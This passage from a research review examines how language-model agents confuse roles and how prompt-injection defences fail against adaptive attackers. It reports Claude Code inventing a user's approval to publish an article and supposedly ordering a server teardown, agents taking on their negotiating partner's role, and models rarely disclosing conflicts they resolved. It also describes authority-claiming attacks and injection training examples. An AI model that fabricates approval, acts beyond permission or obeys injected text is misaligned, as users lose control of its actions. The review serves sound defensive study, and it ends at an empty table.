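The system message gave little protection in some models. The table compares how often the later of two ordinary lines won with how often a policy from the operator (the business running the agent) won when it came first. The policy was in the system message, except on gpt-oss, where it was in the developer message.

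| Model family | Later line wins, among user, tool and memory lines | Operator's policy wins against a later line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69–89% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63–76% |

Qwen 3 mostly followed whatever came last. When the gpt-oss models acted, they mostly followed the operator's policy, but they often took no action. Across all replies, the smaller model followed the policy 35% of the time and the larger 51%. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system, developer and user messages, so the contrast with Qwen 3 suggests that such training helps. It doesn't prove this, because the two families also differ in their chat formats and the rest of their training.

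Laddha and colleagues sent the operator's policy in two ways: in the real system or developer role, which is supposed to carry authority, or in a user message with a plain-text label that called it operator policy, which anyone could have typed. The policy came first in both cases. In tasks that required calling a tool or writing a file, every model did worse when the policy was in the real role than when it was in the labeled user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points, both with and without reasoning.

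However, the tag itself may not be the cause. All three chat formats put tool descriptions in the system or developer turn, so a policy in the real role sat beside them, while the labelled version came after them. In formatting tasks, which involved no tools, the real role's disadvantage disappeared in every model, and on gpt-oss the real role helped by 11–14 points. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the test with the tool descriptions placed elsewhere.

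Whichever instruction they followed, the models rarely mentioned the other one. A keyword search, which could have missed some unusual phrasings, found that at most 2.92% of the replies that resolved a two-way conflict flagged or hedged it. Pandey found a similar pattern in conflicts between notes and skill files, where 89% of the replies in 1,383 runs on three open-weight models did not disclose the contradiction. When the agent acted through a tool, it almost never wrote any text. The garden's treasurer could not tell from the reply that the agent had followed an old note instead of one of her instructions.

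Pandey also found that moving the skill file closer to the task made models follow it more often in conflicts about facts or procedures. This happened in all six combinations of the three models and two conflict types. If position made no difference, all six would shift in the same direction only about 3% of the time. The effect reversed in conflicts about output format, so models don't always favor the nearest instruction. Telling the models that the skill file took absolute precedence raised compliance in the two stronger ones, but they still disobeyed in 3–10% of runs. The same statement reduced the smallest model's compliance in conflicts about facts and procedures.

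### When the model is not the assistant

A model's output goes in the assistant turn, whatever role the model is playing. If a garden's agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, for example, it has to act as a customer while writing in the assistant turn, and chat training gives it little practice in the customer role.

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had customer agents negotiate with seller agents over cars, hotel rooms and industrial supplies in more than 2,500 conversations. They say an agent is "echoing" when it drops its own role and takes on its partner's. In one hotel conversation, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

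Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the kind of deal. GPT-4o judged the conversations and agreed with human annotators on 91% of a sample of 150. Since 93% of all conversations ended in a deal, a test that only counted deals would have missed the problem, even if the customer's agent had bought the room on terms that suited the hotel.

Customer agents echoed more than seller agents did. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data favours the business side of such conversations, but they did not test this. The sellers ran on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the customers included Gemini 2.5 Flash, which echoed in 64–73% of its conversations. Part of the gap may therefore come from the models rather than their roles. Having the same pair of models swap roles would show how much.

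Reasoning lowered the average rate of echoing only slightly, from 37.7% to about 33%, whether the effort was low, medium or high. Clearer instructions didn't solve the problem either. Some customer agents were told in their prompt that they represented only the customer's interests and were not responsible for the hotel's revenue, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed most of the time.

The most promising remedy made each agent declare its role in a separate field with every reply, and the rate fell to 9%. But the researchers could test this only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini models did not support the format together with tools. The 9% therefore excludes the worst performer and can't be compared with the overall average. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

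Echoing was also less common when the two roles differed more. In simulated medical consultations, it appeared only in GPT-5 (2%), the Gemini 2.5 models (15–18%) and the smaller Llama model (30%). The researchers think the clear difference in authority between doctor and patient may help keep the roles separate.

A related problem arises when developers test an assistant using a model that imitates human users. The model is too cooperative. It writes long, tidy requests and carries on after failures that would make a real person give up, so the assistant looks better than it is. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause in the model's activations.

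They took 720 real conversations and had the model reflect on each one twice, from the user's point of view and from the assistant's. They then averaged the difference between the activations at the start of the two reflections:

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>d</sub> [*h*(*d*, user) − *h*(*d*, assistant)]

where *h* is the activation at a given layer, *d* is a conversation and *N* is the number of conversations. Because both reflections concern the same conversation, its topic should largely cancel out, and *v* should point from "assistant" towards "user".

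Adding this vector to the activations of Qwen 3.5 9B made its requests shorter and more casual. Another model rated, on a five-point scale, how closely the requests resembled those of real users. Adding the vector raised the score from 1.5 to 3.8, higher than when the researchers instead told the model to write like a user. Subtracting the vector lowered the score to 1.05.

Steering reproduced a user's decisions much less well. In a test on real conversations, it raised the rate at which the model predicted that the user would give up from 48% to 67%, but the model predicted the right moment in no more than 6% of cases. In longer simulations, steering exaggerated the behaviour the model had been told to imitate, by an average of 17.9 percentage points relative to real users.

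Jeong and colleagues showed that an internal direction influences whether the model talks like a user or an assistant. Their result fits the idea that models fall back on an assistant habit, but it doesn't show where the habit came from. Comparing the same model before and after chat training would tell us more about its origin. They also found that the user signal weakens over a long simulation. In a separate study, echoing began only after seven turns on average. The two findings may be related, but the studies used different models, and Jeong and colleagues did not measure echoing.

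### Several people in one conversation

The garden's committee poses another problem, because the model keeps its usual role but has to tell several people apart. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on group tasks, with each person's name written into the user message. When the users' requests conflicted, models carried out the valid ones less accurately. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy dropped from 94.2% to 86.8%, and that of GLM-5.3, the best model overall, dropped from 94.2% to 91.2%.

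Conflicting requests are harder to satisfy even when they all come from one person, so Yang and colleagues ran matched controls on four older models. In the meeting task, the agent had to find a time that suited everyone. In the control, one organiser answered for all the participants, whose calendars stayed the same, and the agent succeeded 15–32 percentage points more often. They conclude that the main difficulty is tracking separate people.

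However, the control changed more than the number of identities. One organiser reading from calendars provides information in a more orderly way than several simulated people negotiating. The quality of the simulation also matters, since success fell by 3–28 points when a weaker model played the participants. Some of the gain may therefore come from easier conversations rather than from having fewer identities to track.

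Removing the other people did not consistently help in the remaining two tasks. In the instruction task, the control kept only one person with top authority. In the privacy task, where the agent guards confidential data, the control kept only one speaker at a time. The table shows the change in percentage points for each model.

| Model | Meetings arranged (calendars shared at the start) | Conflicting instructions carried out | Confidential data protected |
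|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +23.4 | −7.1 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | +31.5 | +0.3 | −31.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +26.9 | +5.8 | −4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | +21.4 | +11.0 | −8.5 |

Removing the extra people did not help in every case. GPT-5.2 never leaked data in a group but leaked it in 32% of episodes when it was alone with an attacker, which suggests that extra people do not simply overload the models. The presence of legitimate users seems to have made GPT-5.2 more guarded, but too much so, because in a group it also failed to serve many people who were entitled to the data.

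In another variation, the researchers gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title and stated in the prompt that titles did not count. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, while the other three models' scores hardly changed. Sonnet's responses were apparently still influenced in part by the usual pattern of managers outranking interns.

Models also mix up different people when nobody is giving orders. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a benchmark from Tencent and Fudan University, has 405 tasks built on everyday material such as group chats and personal notes. The best model, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of them. In group chats, models often lost track of who was who. Longer material did not make tasks much harder, which suggests that the problem isn't just the amount of text.

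### Models that answer for the user

Models sometimes write the user's side of the conversation and then act on it. The public evidence for this is mainly individual reports. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, January 2026) describes two incidents with Anthropic's coding agent. In one, Dwyer asked it to preview an article and list the five worst typos. It found five, wrote itself a message saying that they were all intentional and that it should deploy, and published the article. When he asked what had happened, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" In the other, Claude asked whether it should repeat an incomplete flight search, then answered as Dwyer that the existing results were enough and that he would check the missing routes himself.

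He reversed the damage easily. But he had been running his coding agents with their permission checks switched off, so an invented approval was enough to publish the article.

In April, Dwyer (2026) returned to the subject in *Claude mixes up who said what*, citing a Reddit user whose Claude gave itself an instruction to tear down a server and then attributed it to the user. Another reader supplied a transcript in which Claude asked whether to commit its work and treated its own question as approval. These examples don't show how often this happens. Dwyer saw several cases in one day and then none for months.

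He first blamed the harness, saying that this software labels some of Claude's internal messages as the user's. That would explain why Claude is so sure that the user wrote them. After readers reported similar behaviour in other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT, he noted their doubts about this explanation. Neither of his posts includes a response from Anthropic. Ye and colleagues treat the pattern as role confusion, a fault in the model.

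The two faults would look the same on the screen, so telling them apart would require the model's complete input, with its tags. If the harness put Claude's words under a user tag, Claude read the tag correctly and the software needs fixing. If the words were under an assistant tag and Claude still took them for the user's, the model made the mistake. Both could also contribute, for example if a model wrote the marker that opens a user's turn and continued from there, and the harness failed to stop it and recorded the invented turn as genuine.

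In the role-probe results, a user's writing style outweighed the wrong role tag. This makes a fault in the model plausible, but the results come from open models and from text that real users wrote.

Some readers also noticed that the confusion tends to occur when a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the maximum input a model can take. The cause might be overload in the model or, equally plausibly, a fault in the harness, because agent software often summarises or trims the history at that stage and could mislabel part of it.

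### Telling the explanations apart

At least four things could explain why models lose track of roles they were not trained on: they may rely on cues from familiar formats, revert to being an assistant, fail to reliably apply a rule they have been given, or have too much to keep track of.

The explanation with the strongest evidence is that models rely on familiar cues. When Laddha and colleagues moved one of two short lines into a separate message without changing the wording, the model often changed which line it followed. Overload can't explain this, because there was very little to keep track of, and neither can a habit of acting as an assistant.

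Failure to apply a rule is a separate problem. In another test, Laddha and colleagues numbered the instructions by priority and told the models to follow the one with the lower number. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-122B followed the rule in 95% of the replies that chose an instruction, up from 76% without it. Yet no model reliably respected even two priority levels in 95% of all usable replies. Reasoning also greatly improved GPT-5.4's score on ManyIH-Bench but made almost no difference to echoing. Echoing therefore probably doesn't come from failing to work out what the instructions require.

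Overload is the hardest explanation to assess. Laddha and colleagues varied the number of instructions from 2 to 12 and found no consistent effect, but with only ten sets of instructions they could have missed a modest one. In ManyIH-Bench, the numbers of instructions, levels and conflicts all increase together. In the meeting task, removing people also made the conversation simpler. A better experiment would add speakers who say nothing relevant, which would increase the number of identities without changing the task.

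The steering experiments give causal support for the assistant habit, at least for style. Echoing could also happen because a model simply imitates the text in its context. Either explanation could account for a customer agent that starts to sound like a helpful seller, but the assistant habit doesn't explain why some sellers drifted into the customer's role. Pairing the customer agent with a curt, unhelpful seller could help distinguish the two explanations. The customer agent would become curt if it was imitating the seller and helpful if it was reverting to the assistant habit.

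None of these studies trained a model on the missing roles, which would directly test whether the mismatch causes the confusion. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same conversations, one with separate tags for a second user and for saved notes, and the other with both placed in the usual user role. If the mismatch is the cause, the first copy should confuse these sources less often, but it should fail again on a source that neither copy was trained on, such as a sub-agent's report.

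## Why can a defence score well on a benchmark and still fail?

A defence can score well on a benchmark and still fail because the benchmark's attacks are fixed, whereas real attackers can change theirs after each failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Many benchmarks also count only one attempt per task. How much retrying helps an attacker depends on what they learn from each failure and on whether the model is slightly weak on many tasks or very weak on a few.

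### What a fixed test rewards

A static benchmark tests a defence against attacks written in advance. The most common one in research on agents is AgentDojo, which gives an agent simulated tools for office work, banking, travel and Slack messages. It pairs users' tasks with attackers' goals, and a program checks whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. Its stock attack is a template into which the tester inserts that goal.

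Tests built from an attack template take few resources to run and are easy to repeat, but a developer can score well on them by training a model on similar attacks or building a filter that catches them. A high score is therefore little evidence that a model would resist unfamiliar attacks, such as forged reasoning.

Nasr and colleagues' results for GPT-5 Mini show that a model can score perfectly on a static test and still be vulnerable. With no added defence, the model resisted the stock attack on every task, but an adaptive attack succeeded on 75% of them. The stock attack also failed on every task when the researchers added each of seven defences in turn, so the static test couldn't show whether any of them helped. The adaptive attack succeeded on 47–81% of tasks, depending on the defence.

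Newer models show a similar gap. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) found that the stock attack succeeded on 10.4% of AgentDojo tasks against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. The best adaptive attacker in the study succeeded on 84.1%, with up to 41 attempts per task.

### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

Of the twelve defences, three change the prompt, for example by marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request. Three train the model to resist attacks. Four are filters, which are separate models that check text for signs of an attack. Two rely on a secret, such as a hidden test question whose answer should change if the model has started following instructions in outside text.

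Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack. One followed the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input affect the output. Another trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and a third had a language model repeatedly revise its attacks. The fourth came from human attackers in a competition.

The table shows the results for the seven defences added to Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 80 tasks from AgentDojo. The adaptive column shows the share of tasks for which the revising model found a working injection within 800 queries.

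| Defence | Approach | Stock attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request | Prompt | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
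| MELON | Secret | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. An agent that does less gives an attacker fewer chances, so a low attack success rate is hard to interpret without the last column.

The trained defences did no better. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama trained to resist injections, and the reported success rate for attacks against it on AgentDojo's static test was 2%. The adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed on every request in the researchers' test.

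These attackers had a lot of help. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the section of each paper explaining how the defence worked, and it trained against each target in 32 sessions of five rounds. For some defences, its score came from the probabilities the target model gave to particular words, which an outsider usually can't see. The revising model received the target's replies and tool calls and, when attacking a filter, the filter's confidence score.

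The revising attacker did better when it knew how a defence worked, but it could often succeed without knowing. Against MELON on a Llama model, it succeeded on 76% of tasks without knowing about the defence and on 95% when it knew the design. It also rarely needed all the queries it was allowed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful attack took 13 queries with no defence and between 14 and 46 with one.

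The human competition had $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they didn't know whether a defence was present. People and the revising model both attacked 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each of these, while the model succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counts as broken if any of up to several hundred people broke it. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the model.

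The success rate per submission was often low, and sometimes higher with a defence than without one. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard. The difference probably reflects who chose to submit and what they submitted, rather than the filter helping attackers. Some prizes went to the shortest working attack, which encouraged people to keep shortening attacks that already worked.

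Adapting an attack doesn't always make it stronger. SecurityWeek reports that when Google tested defences for Gemini 2.0, adaptation raised the attack's success rate in 16 of 24 cases. An adaptive test can also miss a weakness. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind report in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when Google restricted the attacker to a single family of techniques. The general attacker had evidently not tried everything in that family.

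Attackers that aim only for a high success rate tend to reuse whatever works. The attacker that broke 84.1% of tasks against Qwen claimed authority in over 99% of its successes. A defence that blocked such claims might do very well against this attacker and still be vulnerable to others. (The same narrowness is a problem when developers train on these attacks.) A failed adaptive attack therefore shows only that this attacker couldn't break the defence with this budget.

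### What an attacker gains from feedback

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much an attacker's persistence matters. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a model has a job, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to support tickets, and an attacker controls part of its input. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, with five battles per pairing in each scenario, 945 in all.

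Each battle lasted up to 15 rounds. The attacker could see its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and feedback from the scoring program. The defender started each round with no memory of earlier ones, as a chatbot would if someone kept opening new conversations. The table shows the share of battles that the attacker had won by each round.

| Defender | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 |
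|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 7.3% | 13.0% | 16.8% |

These figures come from the revised paper. Jain and colleagues' ICML abstract gives a somewhat higher range, 8.3–19.0% for 15 rounds. In both versions, all three models would have looked almost perfectly secure in a test that stopped after one round.

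More attempts alone did not produce this rise. On three scenarios, attackers with 15 attempts won 13 of 36 battles when they could see their history and none of 36 when they couldn't. The history may help attackers avoid repeating failed attempts and work out why those attempts failed, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Successful attacks were also fairly specific to the model they first worked on. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences, which worked again in 67% of trials on the same model but in only 12% on the other two models. A benchmark built from attacks on one model can therefore make a different model look safer than it is. Transfer between models was very uneven, however, and sequences that had worked on GPT-5.4 also worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials.

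The averages hide large differences between scenarios. In one scenario, the defender had to protect a previous user's password. In a larger follow-up test, Opus leaked it in 30 of 60 battles, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. In another scenario, the defender had to judge a conference paper whose author had slipped forged reviewer scores into a rebuttal. Gemini accepted the paper in 26 of 60 battles, GPT-5.4 in 1 and Opus in none.

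A defence can also stop one attack but not another. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the prompt telling the model to distrust later additions that contradicted the original material. Successful attacks with forged scores fell from 13 of 45 to zero, but password leaks stayed at 18 of 45. A benchmark that tested only forged scores would have made the added paragraph look like a complete solution.

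None of the 945 battles involved real tools, and in most of them a program checked the output text against a rule, so some "successes" were mild. In one scenario, the attacker won if a forbidden account number appeared in a list of tasks, even if the task was to investigate a suspicious transfer. A broader scoring rule, which counted any appearance of protected text, raised the number of wins from 108 to 152.

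### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker's chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a success rate of 1%, that chance is about 63% over 100 attempts.

A benchmark reports an average over many tasks, and an attacker who keeps trying may break many tasks or only a few for the same average. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the average success rate per attempt is 1%. If every task has a 1% rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each should break about 63 of them. If ten tasks have a 10% rate and the others can't be broken, the attacker should break just those ten. If two tasks have a 50% rate and the others can't be broken, the attacker should break just those two.

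In general, for *n* tasks with success rates *p*<sub>i</sub> and an average rate *p̄*:

(1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> [1 − (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)^*k*] ≤ 1 − (1 − *p̄*)^*k*

The left side is the share of tasks an attacker should expect to break, and the right side is what the formula predicts from the average. The two sides differ because repeated attempts add little on a task that is already easy to break. Over 100 attempts, raising a task's per-attempt success rate from 1% to 2% increases the chance of breaking it from 63% to 87%, but raising the rate from 50% to 51% barely changes that chance.

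Published results show that benchmarks can overestimate how well a defence works. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the security firm Gray Swan's figures for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operates a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Damianakis and Psounis attacked Claude Haiku 5.5 on 97 AgentDojo tasks, starting with the stock attack and then adapting.

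| Model tested | Reported by | First attempt | Total attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | VentureBeat | 17.8% | 200 | about 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Damianakis and Psounis | 4.1% | up to 529 | about 100% | 6.2% |
| Three models, pooled | Jain and colleagues | 0.3% | up to 15 | 5% | 11.4% |

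Haiku 5.5 is the extreme case. The stock attack succeeded on four tasks, and hundreds of further attempts raised the total to six. Nearly all of the weakness this attacker exposed was in a handful of tasks, but it ran on a mid-sized open model, and a stronger attacker might have exposed more.

In the last row, the formula's prediction is too low. The formula doesn't allow for attackers improving as they go, as these did. The prediction is rough because the first-round rate is based on only three successes, but the comparison of attackers with and without their history also suggests that they improved.

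A few weak tasks matter more when the attacker can choose which task to target. If two of the hundred tasks the community garden's agent performs are easy to exploit, an attacker who can reach it only through one form, picked at random, has a 2% chance of hitting a weak task. An attacker who can send it any kind of email can search for the weak tasks and will probably find one.

A single success rate is therefore not enough to judge a defence. A report should state how many attempts the attacker made at each task, what the attacker knew about the defence, what feedback it received, and how much computing or human effort it used. It should also show how the successes were spread across the tasks and how well the agent still did its ordinary work. The result also depends on which model is attacking. Opus 4.6 lost 14.3% of its battles when the attacker was Opus and 2.9% when it was GPT-5.4.

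The setting can matter as much as any of these factors, so a score that combines settings can misrepresent each of them. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while the success rate of attacks on the graphical interface reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

A defence that stops every attack in a benchmark may still fail in use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's result that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2% of scenarios (at 95% confidence). The result also covers only the kinds of attack the testers tried.

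### How many attempts does a real attacker get?

One objection is that adaptive tests give the attacker too much help. Damianakis and Psounis told their attacker what the user had asked for, but they accept that a real attacker rarely knows this and risks being caught with each failed attempt. They don't present their figures as estimates of real-world risk.

Feedback and memory make a large difference. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, attackers without their history never won. In another test, attackers won 57% of battles against a defender that forgot each attempt and 31% against one that remembered the conversation. A company can also limit the rate of attempts and ban accounts that keep failing.

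The reply is strongest for an agent that a company uses only internally. An outsider can't practise on it, may never learn how it responded, and could alert the security team with a clumsy attempt. Testing such an agent against hundreds of attacks with full feedback probably overstates the danger from outsiders, though not from employees.

It is much weaker for a product that anyone can use. An attacker can practise on their own account, where nobody else sees the failures, and plant only the attack that worked. The 67% replay rate on the same model suggests that such an attack would often work again on the victim's agent, although that agent may have different instructions and tools. If the model's weights are openly available, the attacker can practise on a private copy, and no one can ban them.

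Practising on a different model is less reliable but can still work. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a month-long public contest in which people broke every agent. It reports that 15% to 50% of attacks transferred to other models, depending on the model. Jain and colleagues found a lower average of 12%, possibly because the models and attacks were different.

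Account bans work best against jailbreaks, because the attacker has to use an account. With indirect injection, the account belongs to the victim. A company can block the web page or sender once it notices the attack, but it may not notice if the agent ignores the injection without reporting it.

Even when a company can ban an attacker, the ban's value depends on how easily the attacker can open a new account. Suppose that each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success and that the company bans an account after ten failures. The attacker then has about a 10% chance of succeeding with one account and about a 63% chance with ten.

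## Can training make a model respect roles?

Training can make a model follow the instruction hierarchy much more reliably, but it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from recognising roles rather than recognising attacks. Some trained models resist almost every fixed attack and most of the adaptive attacks that researchers have tried on them, with little loss of ordinary usefulness. Researchers would have to put the same instruction in different roles to separate the two explanations, but few do. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, and found that a model trained on the hierarchy responded almost identically in both roles.

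### Turning conflicts into examples

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues used language models to generate examples of correct behaviour for training a model to follow the hierarchy.

For instructions that don't conflict, "The Instruction Hierarchy" splits a request with several parts, such as a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and puts the parts in different roles. It then trains the model to reply as if the whole request had been in the system message. These examples teach the model to keep obeying lower roles when nothing in a higher role conflicts.

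The researchers trained the model to respond to conflicting instructions as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. In one example, the system message asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text contains a statement that the model is now a greeting bot and must output a greeting. The correct reply lists the verbs in that statement. To collect such replies, the researchers told a model to treat any instructions in the text as data, discarded the cases where the injection still worked, and trained on the rest with the warning removed. For web pages, they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write injections, rewarding it when they misled the first.

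They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples. Its defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, and its resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. It also started to ignore or refuse some harmless requests, which the researchers expected to fix with more data.

### Training on right and wrong answers

*StruQ* (2024) simplifies the problem to two kinds of text, the developer's prompt and the data it applies to. Software in front of the model puts each in its own section, marked by special delimiters, and removes any such delimiters from the data. Some training examples have an instruction injected into the data, and the model is trained to ignore it.

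*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the delimiters and the filter but also shows the model what a wrong answer looks like:

1. Take an instruction and its data from an existing training set. In the paper's example, the instruction asks for a Python function, and the data says that it should determine whether a number is prime.
2. Add an unrelated instruction to the data, in this case a question about whether dinosaurs exist.
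3. Pair a desired reply, which writes the function, with an undesired one, which answers the question about dinosaurs.
4. Train the model to make the desired reply more likely relative to the undesired one.

A program can build these pairs by joining pieces of text, so nobody has to label them. About 90% of the injections only add the new instruction. The other 10% include a fake completed reply before the instruction, so that the original task appears to be over.

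According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), SecAlign keeps attack success rates near zero even against strong optimised attacks. But the paper also presents attacks tailored to the model's architecture that break defences of this kind. Nasr and colleagues also broke SecAlign's successor, Meta SecAlign, with an adaptive attack.

Both methods teach a model never to obey the data section. That rule suits a program that summarises documents, but is less suitable for the community garden's agent, because the treasurer may want the agent to follow the directions on a supplier's order page.

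### The shortcuts models learn

Wang and colleagues suspected that hierarchy training teaches models to spot attacks without regard to their role. In the usual training and testing, attacks always appear in a lower role, so a model can score well without checking the role.

They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on that of Wallace and colleagues. They wrote system messages that restricted what the model could do, and user requests that it should refuse under those restrictions. They then added an instruction to ignore the restrictions, either in the user's message, where it has no authority to lift them, or in the system message, where it does.

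| Model | Refuses when the override is in the user's message | Refuses when the override is in the system message |
|---|---|---|
| Before hierarchy training | 100% | 74% |
| After hierarchy training | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Moving the override changed the refusal rate by 26 percentage points before training and by 0.6 points afterwards. The test is imperfect because a system message that sets restrictions and then cancels them contradicts itself, so refusing is a defensible response. Wang and colleagues also built their own version of the training, so OpenAI's model might have behaved differently.

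They next removed attacks from the training data so that a model couldn't memorise them. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be read as either data or an instruction. In one, the system message is an instruction to classify the answer to a question as a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user writes, "What if humans could live forever?" The model should reply "Hypothetical" and not speculate about immortality.

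This training helped, but the model had partly learned to identify roles by the type of task. For example, it obeyed a user who asked for a grammar check, apparently because grammar checks had appeared as system instructions in training. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its replies stayed largely the same. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its resistance to one set of prompt-extraction attacks from 33% to 96%, and to one set of hijacking attacks from 33% to 72%.

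The model had also learned to give authority to whatever came first. On one type of attack, its accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% when a few general remarks, such as "You are an AI assistant", came before the main instruction. In another test, similar remarks did much less damage when they came after the main instruction. Inserting blank filler also weakened the instruction, as did changing only the position numbers that the model receives with each token. Distance from the start therefore seems to matter in itself. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that gpt-oss-20b identifies system text mainly by its position.

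More training examples also reduced this problem. But Wang and colleagues expect any training set to create new shortcuts, so developers would keep finding and patching them.

### Marking the role of every token

Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn shortcuts because the ordinary prompt format marks roles only weakly, with a single tag at the start of each message.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model with a fixed gap, *d*, between the position numbers of the system message and those of the user's message. If the system message ends at position 8, the user's message starts at 9 + *d* instead of 9. The order of tokens within each message stays the same, but every user token now has a number that sets it apart from the system tokens. They report that models separated the two roles substantially better.

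*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) marks the role more directly. A model starts by turning each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. This method adds a second list that depends only on the token's role:

*e*<sub>m</sub> = *E*<sub>token</sub>[*x*<sub>m</sub>] + *E*<sub>role</sub>[*h*<sub>m</sub>]

where *x*<sub>m</sub> is the *m*th token, and *h*<sub>m</sub> is a number from 0 to 3 for its place in the hierarchy. The model learns the role embeddings during fine-tuning. *ASIDE* (2025) also proposes to separate instructions from data in the model's architecture.

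The software assigns these marks, so an attacker who controls only the words on a web page can't change them. But the model still has to learn to give them more weight than the style of the text, and training could again teach it to rely on an easier cue.

Each additional source also needs its own mark and its own training examples. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes preference training for five levels and says no earlier published method went beyond three or four. ManyIH-Bench has tasks with up to twelve levels.

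### Rewarding the right response to a conflict

OpenAI's more recent work uses reinforcement learning. In March 2026, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, published a training set together with a precise version of the hierarchy. Let *B*<sub>0</sub> be all possible replies, and let *C*<sub>i</sub> be the replies that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, counting down from system through developer and user to tool. At each step, the set of acceptable replies becomes:

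*B*<sub>i</sub> = *B*<sub>i−1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>i</sub> if any reply is in both sets, and *B*<sub>i</sub> = *B*<sub>i−1</sub> otherwise

If a developer allows one haiku and the user asks for three, the model can't satisfy both, so the developer's limit takes priority. If the user asks for a haiku about tomatoes, the model can follow both instructions.

Each training task has a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for a lower-priority message, and a short program that grades the reply. The instructions are simple, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN, so that failures result from the conflict between the two messages rather than the difficulty of the task. Grading by program also avoids the risk that the model learns to fool a judge.

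A model could pass the PIN tasks by refusing any request that mentions a PIN. To discourage this, Guo and colleagues added tasks that require a particular word or an exact output format, which a model would fail by refusing. Another group of tasks uses harmless requests that look forbidden. For example, the system message might give a password and say it isn't confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to reveal it.

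During training, an attacking model without safety restrictions fills the empty slot. It proposes a message, tests it on the current version of the model being trained, sees whether the reply passed, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts. The model being trained then answers the final message several times, and training reinforces the replies that pass. The attacker doesn't learn, but its attacks get harder because it keeps testing them on an improving model.

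The table compares GPT-5-Mini with the trained version. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
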